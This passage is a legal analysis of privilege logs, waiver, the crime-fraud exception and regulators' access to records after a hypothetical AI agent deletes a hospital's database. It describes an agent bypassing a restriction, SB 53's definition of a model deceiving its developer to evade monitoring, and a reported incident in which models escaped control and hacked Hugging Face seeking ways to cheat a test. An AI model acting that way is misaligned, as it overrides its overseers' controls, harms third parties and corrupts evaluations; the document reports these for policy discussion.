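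Judges often read a sample when there are too many documents to read them all. In *Garner*, Judge Lasnik called for the first two documents on each page of Amazon's privilege log. In a separate antitrust case, *Frame-Wilson v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2025), Judge Chun let the plaintiffs choose 100. Amazon gave up 15 without waiting for a ruling. Chun read the other 85 and ordered Amazon to produce 54, some with redactions, according to eDiscovery Today's *54 Out of 85 Documents Reviewed* (2025). Amazon therefore gave up or was ordered to produce 69 of the 100, at least in part, even though more than 200 lawyers had just spent eight months rechecking its privilege claims. The plaintiffs had presumably picked the documents with the weakest claims, so the error rate across the whole log may have been lower.

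Sampling is a good way to find out whether a company claims privilege too broadly, but a poor way to find one important event. If a judge drew 100 of the 40,000 events at random, the chance of including the command that deleted the tables would be one in 400. To find that command, the patient should ask the judge to read everything the agent recorded in the minutes before the deletion.

In camera review is also less fair to the other side, which doesn't know what the judge is reading. A judge who doesn't know how agents work may mistake a passage of reasoning text for legal strategy, and the patient's expert is not there to explain it. One answer is for the court to appoint a special master to handle that part of the case. Westmore said one "appears warranted" in *Affinity*, where Apple had withheld more than 40,000 documents and the court lacked the resources to resolve the dispute quickly.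 She was also concerned that Apple had produced what looked like two copies of the same document, one with a passage blacked out as privileged and the other with that passage visible. For a run log, the judge could choose a special master with software experience.

### When a bad log costs the company its privilege

A judge can treat a missing or inadequate privilege log as a waiver of privilege. *Can Failing to Produce a Privilege Log Lead to Waiver of Privilege* (Twigger, 2024) describes *Coker v. Goldberg & Associates* (2024), a New York federal case in which the defendants never produced a log of what they withheld. They lost the privilege and also faced sanctions.

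In the Delaware case, the plaintiff's first log had only 44 entries, none with a description. A second, with 270 entries, arrived almost three months late and one business day before an important witness was due to testify. Laster held that the plaintiff had waived privilege over everything on both logs. The plaintiff later removed most of the entries from the second log, saying that those documents were irrelevant or had already been produced. Laster ordered the plaintiff to produce those documents also. The 11-category log came seven months late, and he found waiver for many categories but asked to see samples from the rest. He also made the plaintiff pay the costs of the dispute.

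Laster explained that if the only penalty for a bad privilege log is an order to write a better one, a party has little to lose by serving a bad one first. This is a good argument for treating privilege as waived when a log is bad. But waiver can expose real legal advice because a lawyer was careless, so Laster distinguished parties who honestly try to fix their mistakes from those who ignore them. His decision does not bind federal judges, though they have similar powers.

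### Disclosure under a Rule 502(d) order

A company might prefer to hand over the whole run log and object to a few passages afterwards, but disclosure normally waives privilege. Rule 502(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a federal judge order that disclosure connected with the lawsuit does not waive privilege in that case or any other federal or state case.

Such an order can be very protective. In a 2024 antitrust case in Illinois, described in Sidley's *November's Notable Cases and Events in E-Discovery* (2024), a former executive of one defendant gave the plaintiffs two thumb drives containing more than 100,000 documents. The company then claimed privilege over about 10,000 of them. It should have anticipated the problem, because the same drives had caused a similar dispute in an earlier case. The judge thought waiver would have been a close question under the ordinary rule, but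 held that the 502(d) order prevented waiver.

The protection a Rule 502(d) order gives depends on its wording. Amazon's order in *Frame-Wilson* mentioned Rule 502(d) but also invoked Rule 502(b), the ordinary rule, which protects a party only if it disclosed something by mistake and had taken reasonable care. Chun applied the ordinary rule and refused to let Amazon take back two documents. Amazon had deliberately produced them with redactions, then decided it should have redacted more heavily.

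With a clear order, the company could give the patient all 40,000 of the hospital agent's events within days. It could later take back event 101, the lawyer's instruction about the cardiology invoices, without losing its privilege claim over other advice. The patient could not then use the instruction as evidence, though her lawyers might already have read it. The order would not protect patients' names or trade secrets, which need a separate order, and it would not force the company to disclose anything it had decided to withhold.

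### What a log leaves out

A privilege log lists only documents that someone requested and that still exist. If the consultant explained the deletion by phone and never wrote record D, the log has no entry for that explanation. It also omits safety tests that nobody wrote down and run logs that the company's system has already erased.

Parties also leave out material that does exist. Courts often excuse them from listing communications with their lawyers that were made after a lawsuit began, as an Illinois federal court did in *Rayome v. ABT Electronics* (2024), according to McGuireWoods' *Courts Disagree About Privilege Log Requirements*. In the FTC's separate antitrust case against Amazon, *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc* (2024), an agreed order went further and excluded many communications with outside lawyers about the investigation before the lawsuit. These exclusions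 save a lot of pointless work, since everyone expects a company to write to its trial lawyers. But the company's lawyers may have carried out most of the 200 reruns of the failure (record B) after the patient sued. A broad exclusion would let them omit the tests that went badly, and she might never know to ask about them. She should insist that no exclusion cover tests of the agent.

A judge may also refuse to make the company search its lawyers' files. In *Dale v. Deutsche Telekom* (2024), mobile phone customers challenging the merger of T-Mobile and Sprint wanted T-Mobile to search the files of 50 people, including three in-house lawyers. Magistrate Judge Cole refused to include the lawyers. He doubted that they had much relevant material, and he expected their privilege logs to be "staggering" and to lead to long private reviews that would take time from other people's cases. eDiscovery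 Today's *Fifty Custodians is Enough, Rules Court* (2024) reported that he also thought it obvious that lawyers' files would produce far more privilege claims than other employees' files. The ruling suits a case in which the lawyers had mainly negotiated a merger, but it would fit the hospital case poorly, because the company's general counsel asked for the safety tests and led the inquiry. If the patient's lawyers want those files, they should explain what they expect to find there and offer to accept a short log.

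Some of these gaps have partial remedies. Berman mentions a court that ordered a party to produce a "destruction/unavailable" log, which could be useful to request where run logs have expired. An ordinary privilege log can also help, because parties have used an opponent's work product claims to show when that opponent first expected litigation. The entry for record D dates the company's expectation of lawsuits to 19 June, two days after the deletion. If the company's system erased the run log on 17 July, the patient can cite that entry to argue that the company already had a duty to save the log.

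## When does a valid claim of privilege fail?

A company may have to hand over documents that were privileged at first, even if its privilege log is accurate. It may have waived privilege, for example by using test results as evidence, as the music publishers did. It can also waive privilege without showing the documents to anyone, by making its own state of mind part of its defense. The crime-fraud exception also removes privilege from communications that a client uses to further a crime or fraud. Authors suing OpenAI for copyright infringement argued both waiver and the crime-fraud exception when the company would not tell them why it had deleted two collections of pirated books.

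### Why did OpenAI delete the books?

In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis. The company made them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on them, and deleted them in mid-2022. *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection* (2025), a brief by authors suing OpenAI, adds that staff called the datasets LibGen1 and LibGen2, and that OpenAI says it has never deleted any other training dataset.

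The reason for the deletion mattered because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant willfully infringed. A message showing that OpenAI deleted the books because it knew it had broken the law would be strong evidence of willfulness.

Stein (2026), in *Opinion & Order*, set out how OpenAI's explanation changed:

| When | What OpenAI said |
|---|---|
| March and April 2024 | It had deleted the datasets because it was not using them |
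| January 2025 | Lawyers had been involved in the decision, so its witness could not discuss the reasons |
| May 2025 | The reasons were privileged, but the authors could ask whether non-use was one of the causes |
| June 2025 | It withdrew its 2024 statements about non-use and promised not to rely on any non-privileged reason |
| July 2025 | It did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons |

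On 24 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce its 2022 written communications with in-house lawyers about the reasons for the deletion. OpenAI also had to produce internal references to Library Genesis that it had withheld as privileged. It had to let the authors question the lawyers under oath for two hours.

Wang doubted that the reasons were privileged, since privilege does not protect facts. But she held that if they were, OpenAI had waived the privilege by disclosing one of them. She also found that OpenAI had made "a moving target" of its claims. Her last ground, which had the widest consequences for other companies, was that denying willful infringement amounted to claiming good faith. LegalReader quotes her as writing that a jury "is entitled to know the basis" for that claim. OpenAI could avoid this waiver only by giving up its good-faith defense and "any factual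 arguments" against willfulness, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025).

In its objection to the order, OpenAI (2025) said that the datasets' non-use had prompted the discussion of deletion but was not one of the privileged reasons for it. Its 21 listed defenses did not include good faith or advice of counsel. It also argued that if simply denying willfulness waived privilege, plaintiffs could obtain any company's legal advice just by accusing it of acting willfully. The plaintiffs replied that OpenAI had offered one innocent explanation and then used privilege to block every question about it. They also said discovery had shown that the datasets were still in use when OpenAI deleted them.

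At a hearing in January 2026, District Judge Stein told OpenAI that its wavering was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But on 6 February he set Wang's order aside. He held that the statement about non-use had not waived privilege, because it did not reveal what any lawyer had advised. OpenAI had always claimed privilege over its communications with lawyers about the deletion, even if some of its later wording was "inartful".

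On good faith, Stein held that a party waives privilege only if it relies on privileged advice to make its case, for instance by asserting that it believed its conduct was lawful. Copyright law distinguishes between denying willfulness and proving innocence. The authors suing OpenAI have to prove willfulness to get the highest damages, while a defendant who proves that it acted innocently can have damages cut to $200 per infringement. A case can end with neither proved. OpenAI had promised not to present a good-faith defense, so it could keep its lawyers' messages private and still argue from the facts that it had not acted willfully.

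Stein's answer on good faith is convincing, because under Wang's rule the accusation alone would force a company to choose between its privilege and its defense. His answer on non-use is less satisfactory for the authors. If a reason for deleting data is not legal advice, OpenAI should have to explain it when asked, leaving out what its lawyers said. Stein agreed that OpenAI was wrong to stop its witness from answering a question about non-privileged facts, but he did not order OpenAI to bring the witness back. That left the authors with a one-line explanation, which OpenAI had since withdrawn.

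### Denying recklessness after an accident

Suppose the injured patient alleges that the AI company was reckless to deploy its agent on a hospital's systems. On Stein's reasoning, the company can deny this, and point out that the agent had no permission to delete tables at launch, without having to disclose record E, counsel's memo to the directors, or the general counsel's advice about the January safety tests. Whether it still risks having to disclose them depends on what its witnesses say.

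If the chief executive testifies that she believed the launch was lawful, she puts her understanding of the law in issue, and the patient can ask for the legal advice that shaped it. The same is true if she says she thought the agent was safe because the lawyers had reviewed the tests. The outcome is less certain if she testifies only that she thought the agent was safe. Stein involved beliefs about legality, whereas recklessness after an accident usually depends on what someone knew about a danger. If she had learned of the four deletions in testing only from a lawyer's memo, the patient would argue that her testimony was misleading without it. The company would answer that the memo might be relevant but that she had not relied on it. Under the appeals court precedent applied in Stein, relevance is not enough. The patient can still ask her whether she knew about the deletions.

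Stein applied federal law as the Second Circuit interprets it. State privilege law would probably apply to the patient's negligence claim, and a state judge might find Wang's view of fairness more persuasive.

The patient can also search records that involved no lawyer for evidence of what executives knew. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the authors and newspapers portions of its president's journal, Bloomberg Law reported.

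### The crime-fraud exception

The law protects legal advice partly because a lawyer may talk a client out of breaking the law. That reason doesn't apply when the client wants the lawyer's help to break it. The client's purpose is generally what matters, so privilege can fail even when the lawyer is innocent. For example, a manager at the AI company might ask counsel to write to the hospital saying that the agent never had permission to delete tables. If the manager knows this is false and wants to avoid paying compensation, his instructions to counsel may lose their privilege even if counsel believed him.

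The standard of proof varies by court. In the Second Circuit, the person seeking the documents must show probable cause to believe that the communication furthered a crime or fraud and that the client intended it to help commit or conceal one. Probable cause means reasonable grounds, a lower standard than "more likely than not". Some courts require the higher standard, as the Ninth Circuit did in a 2007 case about the music service Napster, cited in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026).

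Either standard is hard to meet without having read the communication. In *United States v. Zolin* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed judges to read disputed communications privately to decide whether the exception applies. The person requesting this review must first offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to believe in good faith that the communications may show that the exception applies. Even then, the judge can refuse. A later ruling summarized by Sidley required a factual basis to believe that the party was planning or committing an intentional fraud when it consulted its lawyer, and that it did so to further the fraud.

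Dates on a privilege log might supply that first piece of evidence. The company's system erased the run log on 17 July, a month after the deletion. Suppose the privilege log lists an email of 15 July from the general counsel to the engineer in charge of storage, with the subject "agent logs". The patient cannot read the email, but its date and recipient, together with the missing run log, might persuade a judge to read it. The email should stay privileged if it told the engineer to stop the automatic erasure, but the patient should get it if it told him to let the erasure go ahead so that patients could not use the log.

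Many other attempts to use the crime-fraud exception fail because of timing. The exception covers help with a present or future wrong, so a client can still confess a past one to a lawyer in confidence. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors accused Meta of training its AI models on pirated books. In February 2025, Chhabria (2025) ordered Meta to submit documents for private review, including some from the dispute over the exception. That September, Hixson (2025) refused to apply the exception to a document because the plaintiffs had cited no authority for extending it to one written after the alleged crime was complete.

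Wang reasoned the same way about OpenAI. The alleged crime was downloading pirated books, and any discussion of deleting them came later. The authors argued that the deletion was itself a cover-up and a destruction of evidence. But OpenAI had deleted the datasets about a year before anyone sued it for training on books, and Wang held that uncertainty about whether its conduct was legal did not make the deletion unlawful destruction of evidence. Wang then read a sample of the documents, and Stein later upheld her on both points. He thought her conclusion was stronger because OpenAI had since recovered and produced copies of the datasets, although the authors say the copies are incomplete.

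### What Meta's lawyers told its researchers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that its social media products harmed children and that the company had broken consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents, then took them back, claiming they were privileged. In the documents, Meta researchers discussed what the company's lawyers had told them between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced related lawsuits in federal court.

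In *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, Williams described the advice in four documents after reading them privately. Two recounted advice to remove parts of a study that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government enforcers might use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth covered advice on a presentation to executives about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that the lawyers had used words such as "remove," "block" and "limit."

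The District first argued that Meta had waived privilege. It pointed to a Meta executive's public denial in 2021 that the company had commissioned research and then hidden it, and to testimony from the researchers that it said contradicted their messages. Williams rejected the argument because neither the executive nor the researchers had disclosed any particular legal advice. By the same reasoning, an AI company that publicly boasts about its thorough safety testing does not waive privilege over what its lawyers said about the tests.

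Williams accepted the crime-fraud argument on 23 October 2025. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed its lawyers' advice in order to "obfuscate its potential liability", and gave it seven days to produce the documents. She relied on earlier rulings that extend the exception beyond crime and fraud to other misconduct that undermines the court system. She did not decide whether Meta had committed any misconduct.

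Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget, *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). It asked Williams to reconsider. She refused in January 2026, saying that Meta could not use "sleight of hand" to recharacterize the messages (Curley (2026), *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Meta then asked the D.C. Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, the exceptional remedy that FirstEnergy had won.

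The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported Meta, arguing that lawyers routinely warn employees about loose wording, such as an engineer's offhand "this is negligence", and that almost any such advice could make a company's liability harder to prove. It also objected to a second reason Williams gave in January, that the messages were direct evidence of consumer fraud. The Chamber is right that this second reason goes too far, because a message can be evidence of a fraud without having helped anyone commit it. If relevance were enough, a plaintiff could defeat privilege by pleading fraud.

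The Court of Appeals refused the writ on 16 July 2026. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the court would have stepped in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to further a fraud. The refusal is therefore a much weaker endorsement than a holding that Williams was right.

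In California, Magistrate Judge Kang reached the opposite result on the same four documents. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes his reasoning. Kang agreed that privilege should not protect advice to destroy evidence or alter it irreversibly. But the researchers had discussed some of the edits without making them, and Meta still had the versions from before and after the advice. He ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions so the plaintiffs could compare the versions themselves. If the earlier versions did not exist, the plaintiffs could raise the exception again. Kang also had sworn statements from Meta employees denying that they had destroyed evidence. The Chamber says Williams refused to consider such statements.

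A Los Angeles state court also refused to apply the exception. It held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice on the direction of future research and whether to publish the findings, as long as nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation.

Kang's approach works well when a lawyer edits existing text. If the AI company's general counsel had changed "deleted tables in 4 of 50 tests" to "showed some unexpected behavior", the patient could get both versions and use them to prove to a jury that someone had softened the finding, without needing the lawyer's email.

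It helps her much less if the lawyer prevented the tests. Suppose the general counsel had advised the safety team not to test the agent with full permissions, because bad results would look terrible in court. There would be no earlier version to compare and no evidence to destroy, and the California rulings would probably protect the advice. Williams's broader approach might remove that protection if lawsuits were already pending, but it could also remove protection from a lawyer's sensible advice to a tester not to guess at the cause of a failure.

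The patient might do better to argue that the advice was never privileged. In August 2026, during the trial of four states' claims against Meta, Judge Gonzalez Rogers said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research were business advice. She would not uphold a privilege claim merely because "a lawyer with a business hat on" had told a researcher to change something, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She protected one exhibit that was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion and planned to decide on other communications one by one. She added that even if a lawyer's instruction to revise a report was privileged, a witness could generally still describe the original report's contents.

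### When the lawyers act honestly

Now suppose nobody at the AI company behaves badly after the deletion. The general counsel tells the engineers to save the run log, the outside law firm hires a consultant to investigate and write a report, and the directors receive an honest memo. At trial the company denies that it was reckless and never mentions the report or the memo.

The patient cannot show at-issue waiver, because the company has not relied on any legal advice. The crime-fraud exception does not help her either, even if record D, the consultant's forensic report, concludes that the company ignored its own safety tests. Such a finding would be evidence of carelessness before the accident, and the lawyers commissioned the report afterwards to understand and defend against the claims. Even if ignoring the tests had been a crime, asking a lawyer about it later would not further that crime.

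The report's importance doesn't affect either argument. At-issue waiver depends on how the company chooses to defend itself, and the crime-fraud exception depends on why it consulted its lawyers. An accident investigator who needs the report to protect patients at other hospitals is therefore in the same position as the patient, unless a statute gives the investigator more power or the company waives privilege by sharing the report with an agency.

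The company's choice of defense may also affect which reports become public. If record D supports blaming the hospital, the company will want to use it at trial and will then have to let the patient examine it, but its lawyers will leave the record out of the case if it supports blaming the company.

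## Can US regulators and accident investigators demand privileged records?

A regulator can learn about the hospital deletion if a law requires the company to report it, or by demanding particular records. Reporting laws raise few questions of privilege because they require facts, but California and New York require so few that a company can comply in a short paragraph. A demand for records can cover much more, but the company can usually refuse it on the same grounds it would use against the patient.

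### Incident reports in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
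- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

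Earlier drafts of the bill were broader. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns by limiting some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) now uses the same definition. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that an earlier version had set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies much of California's law but sets a shorter deadline and higher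 penalties:

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
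| What the report contains | The date, why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model | The same |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York's deadline is also harder to postpone, because the 72 hours can start when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, before anyone reaches a conclusion. In California, a company whose lawyers are still investigating might argue that it has not yet "discovered" a critical safety incident.

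Both laws set these penalties only for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue to collect them. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but neither law sets a fine for failing to report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind.

### How little a report has to contain

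Neither law mentions legal privilege. Both let a developer redact the safety documents it must publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but neither lists legal advice as a reason for redaction. Both also state that their duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", which a company could cite to argue that its privilege survives. But privilege would be a poor excuse for not reporting an incident at all, since the company can describe what happened without revealing what its lawyers said about it.

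The hospital deletion would probably not require a report. The company may have built its agent on another firm's model, in which case the company is not a frontier developer. Some patients suffered injuries, but an engineer had given the agent permission to delete tables, so it is doubtful that anyone lost control of it.

Suppose instead that the company trained the model itself, and the agent got around a restriction in order to delete the tables. The company could file this: "On 17 June our AI agent bypassed a restriction and deleted a hospital's scheduling database. Patients missed operations and some were injured. We are reporting this as a loss of control causing bodily injury. It did not involve internal use." That covers all four required items, but it reveals almost nothing in records A to D:

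| Record | What the state learns from the report |
|---|---|
| A, the run log | The date and the result, but none of the 40,000 events |
| B, the lawyers' reruns | Nothing |
| C, the safety tests before launch | Nothing, not even that the agent deleted tables in 4 of 50 tests |
| D, the forensic report | Nothing |

The consultant finished record D on 8 July. California's deadline would have passed on 2 July, and New York's on 20 June if the company understood the incident on the day it happened. Under both laws, a developer "may" amend its report when it learns more, so it does not have to pass on the consultant's findings. Both also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt reasonable statements made in good faith, and a short first report could easily qualify for that exemption.

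Part of Record C might become public another way, because a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before releasing a frontier model. That summary would include tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons, but not tests of whether it deletes hospital tables.

The patient cannot get the incident report from either state through a public records request. She can still ask the company for its copy in discovery, because the exemptions from the states' public records laws do not make the report privileged. The company wrote the report to comply with a public duty, which is also a good reason to deny the report work product protection.

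New York's new office can consider rules requiring further information after a critical safety incident. It could require a detailed factual account without affecting privilege. A rule requiring lawyers' memos would be much easier to challenge, because the act doesn't clearly authorize it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped human control and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the models were looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal test. KQED reported that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

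California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Mission Local. That is understandable given the law's wording, because breaking into someone else's servers is not enough to require a report. Three of the four categories of reportable incident require harm, and two of those require death or bodily injury. The fourth applies only if the models deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

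IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* pointed out that incidents this severe can go entirely unreported in California, New York and Illinois, so policymakers depend on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law. A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), also said the state would need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to expand incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Any expansion could be short-lived, because a draft bill in the US Senate would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

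California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September without needing an incident report, then served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena for more details about the security and risks of its models (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, saying that its lack of safeguards had led to the attack by its “rogue” AI agent (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

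### What an agency subpoena can reach

An agency can demand far more than the four items in an incident report, including the whole run log, the engineers' messages and the test results, and it can question employees under oath. If the company refuses, the agency usually has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena, and the court will normally respect privilege.

Broad powers of inspection do not by themselves override legal privilege. In *Civil Aeronautics Board v. Air Transport Association* (1961), the board that regulated US airlines argued that its statutory right of access to documents included privileged ones. A federal court in Washington disagreed, because only unambiguous legislation could take the privilege away. The California Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Southern California Gas Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* (1990), even though the state's utilities regulator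 has unusually wide powers. On this reasoning, a company can withhold privileged records more easily because SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention privilege.

A regulator therefore gets record A and can argue over the rest much as the patient can. It also has some tools that she lacks. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, can require a company to answer questions in writing before any lawsuit is filed. If the company withholds record D, the agency can ask which command deleted the tables, who authorized it and what earlier tests had shown. The company cannot refuse to state facts it knows merely because a consultant told its lawyers first. But its lawyers will write the answers, and an agency that does not know about the 50 safety tests may not ask the right question.

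### Showing a report to one agency

Suppose the company voluntarily gives record D to a federal regulator that promises confidentiality, and the patient then asks for the same report. The company would want a court to accept "selective waiver", meaning that it gave up its privilege toward the regulator but kept it toward everyone else.

In *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), the Eighth Circuit accepted selective waiver, which lets a company give privileged records to an agency without losing the privilege against others. The company had given the Securities and Exchange Commission a law firm's report on possible bribery. The court feared that companies would stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate if cooperating with the agency exposed the results to everyone. Nearly every other federal appeals court to consider selective waiver has rejected it.

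*In re Columbia/HCA Healthcare Corp. Billing Practices Litigation* (2002) contains one of the fullest discussions of whether a company that gives privileged records to the government can still withhold them from others. The US Justice Department was investigating Columbia/HCA, a hospital company, for defrauding public health insurance programs, and the company handed over its internal billing audits under a confidentiality agreement. Insurers and patients who said it had overcharged them then asked for the audits, and the Sixth Circuit ordered the company to produce them. The court reasoned that privilege exists so that clients can speak openly with their lawyers, not to help the government obtain information. It also said that a company should not be able to use confidentiality as a tactic, showing a document to one opponent and hiding it from another.

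Judge Boggs dissented because he thought that without selective waiver, companies would keep more of these documents from everyone, so the government would receive fewer and private plaintiffs would not receive them either. That is a serious objection, particularly after an accident, when the regulator may need to warn other hospitals within days. But companies do sometimes cooperate without this protection. In *In re Qwest Communications* (2006), the Tenth Circuit noted that the telephone company had given federal agencies some 220,000 pages of privileged material although no court in its region had promised to protect them. We can infer little from the case about how many other companies decided not to take that risk.

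Work product protection is slightly harder to lose, because a company generally has to disclose the material to an adversary to waive it. An agency considering penalties against the company usually counts as an adversary. The Second Circuit has left open a possible exception where the agency agreed to confidentiality or shared a common interest with the company, but the Sixth Circuit held that Columbia/HCA had waived protection despite its confidentiality agreement.

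A company may waive protection for its records even if it only describes them to a regulator by phone. In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), lawyers for a cable manufacturer had described their notes of witness interviews to the Securities and Exchange Commission without handing them over. A magistrate judge in Florida held that these "oral downloads" waived work product protection for the notes they covered. A company is safer if it presents the underlying facts and leaves out its lawyers' account of who said what. Federal prosecutors' guidelines support this approach by giving companies credit for disclosing relevant facts without requiring them to waive privilege.

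The waiver rules can also give the company a reason to resist. If it hands over record D only after a judge has overruled its objections, it has a good argument that it waived nothing, whereas volunteering the report on the first day probably waives privilege. A Rule 502(d) order could protect a voluntary disclosure, but only a federal judge with a pending case can issue one, and an agency often begins investigating before there is a case. Rule 502(a) helps less. It usually limits the waiver to what the company gave a federal agency, so sharing record D should not also expose record E, counsel's memo.

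### Why banks can share more safely

Congress lets banks give privileged records to their supervisors without waiving privilege toward anyone else. The protection, in 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), covers information that any person gives to a federal banking agency, a state bank supervisor, a foreign banking authority or the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in the course of its supervision. If a bank's AI agent deleted customer accounts, the bank could show its regulator a forensic report and still try to withhold it from the customers.

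The statute covers how sharing records with a regulator affects privilege, but it does not clearly give the regulator power to force a bank to share them. Bank regulators say their power to examine a bank's records includes privileged ones, and many bank lawyers disagree. The dispute seldom reaches court because banks depend on their supervisors for approvals and ratings, and they have had less reason to refuse since Congress removed the risk that sharing would waive privilege.

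This exception might also cover AI developers in New York, though lawmakers may not have intended that. The RAISE Act puts its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which is also the state's bank supervisor. Section 1828(x) protects "any person" who submits information to such a supervisor in "any supervisory or regulatory process". A developer that gave the office a privileged forensic report could argue that it is covered even though it is not a bank, and the literal wording supports that argument. A patient would answer that Congress was writing about banking and that a regulator's other duties should not count, which fits the section's purpose better. No court seems to have considered the question, so a cautious lawyer would not rely on the exception.

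### The National Transportation Safety Board

Accident investigators look for ways to prevent future accidents and do not need to prove that anyone is liable. The leading US investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. It cannot fine a company or order it to change a product.

Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can enter property where an accident has happened, examine and test the wreckage, inspect related records and issue subpoenas. The NTSB's statute does not expressly override privilege, so a company could still try to withhold a consultant's report commissioned by its lawyers.

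The NTSB often has less need for such a report because it brings the company's own experts into the investigation. Under its "party system", it can invite the manufacturer or operator to send people with relevant technical knowledge, who help examine the evidence under the NTSB's direction. The company may not send lawyers or representatives of its insurers. If the hospital deletion came under such a system, the engineers who built the agent would go through the run log with the investigators and explain how the agent worked. The company's lawyers could still advise those engineers outside the investigation.

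The system's obvious weakness is that a company that expects lawsuits helps to explain its own accident. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND study for the NTSB, warned about this conflict of interest. Injured people and their lawyers cannot take part, so the company may understand the evidence long before they do. The NTSB can expel a party that breaks its rules, as it did with Tesla in 2018 after the carmaker published information about a fatal crash during the investigation.

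Congress also barred the use of any part of an NTSB report on an accident as evidence in a civil action for damages arising from it (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)). NTSB regulations distinguish that report, which includes the finding of probable cause, from the investigators' factual reports, which litigants may be able to use. An injured person can therefore benefit from the facts but has to prove the cause with her own expert. This makes it somewhat less risky for a company to help the NTSB find the cause, but some risk remains because the facts may support the same conclusion.

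The NTSB has already investigated accidents involving AI. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. This finding answers, for one crash, the question the patient has about the deletion. The NTSB based it largely on the car's data and Uber's technical information rather than on legal advice.

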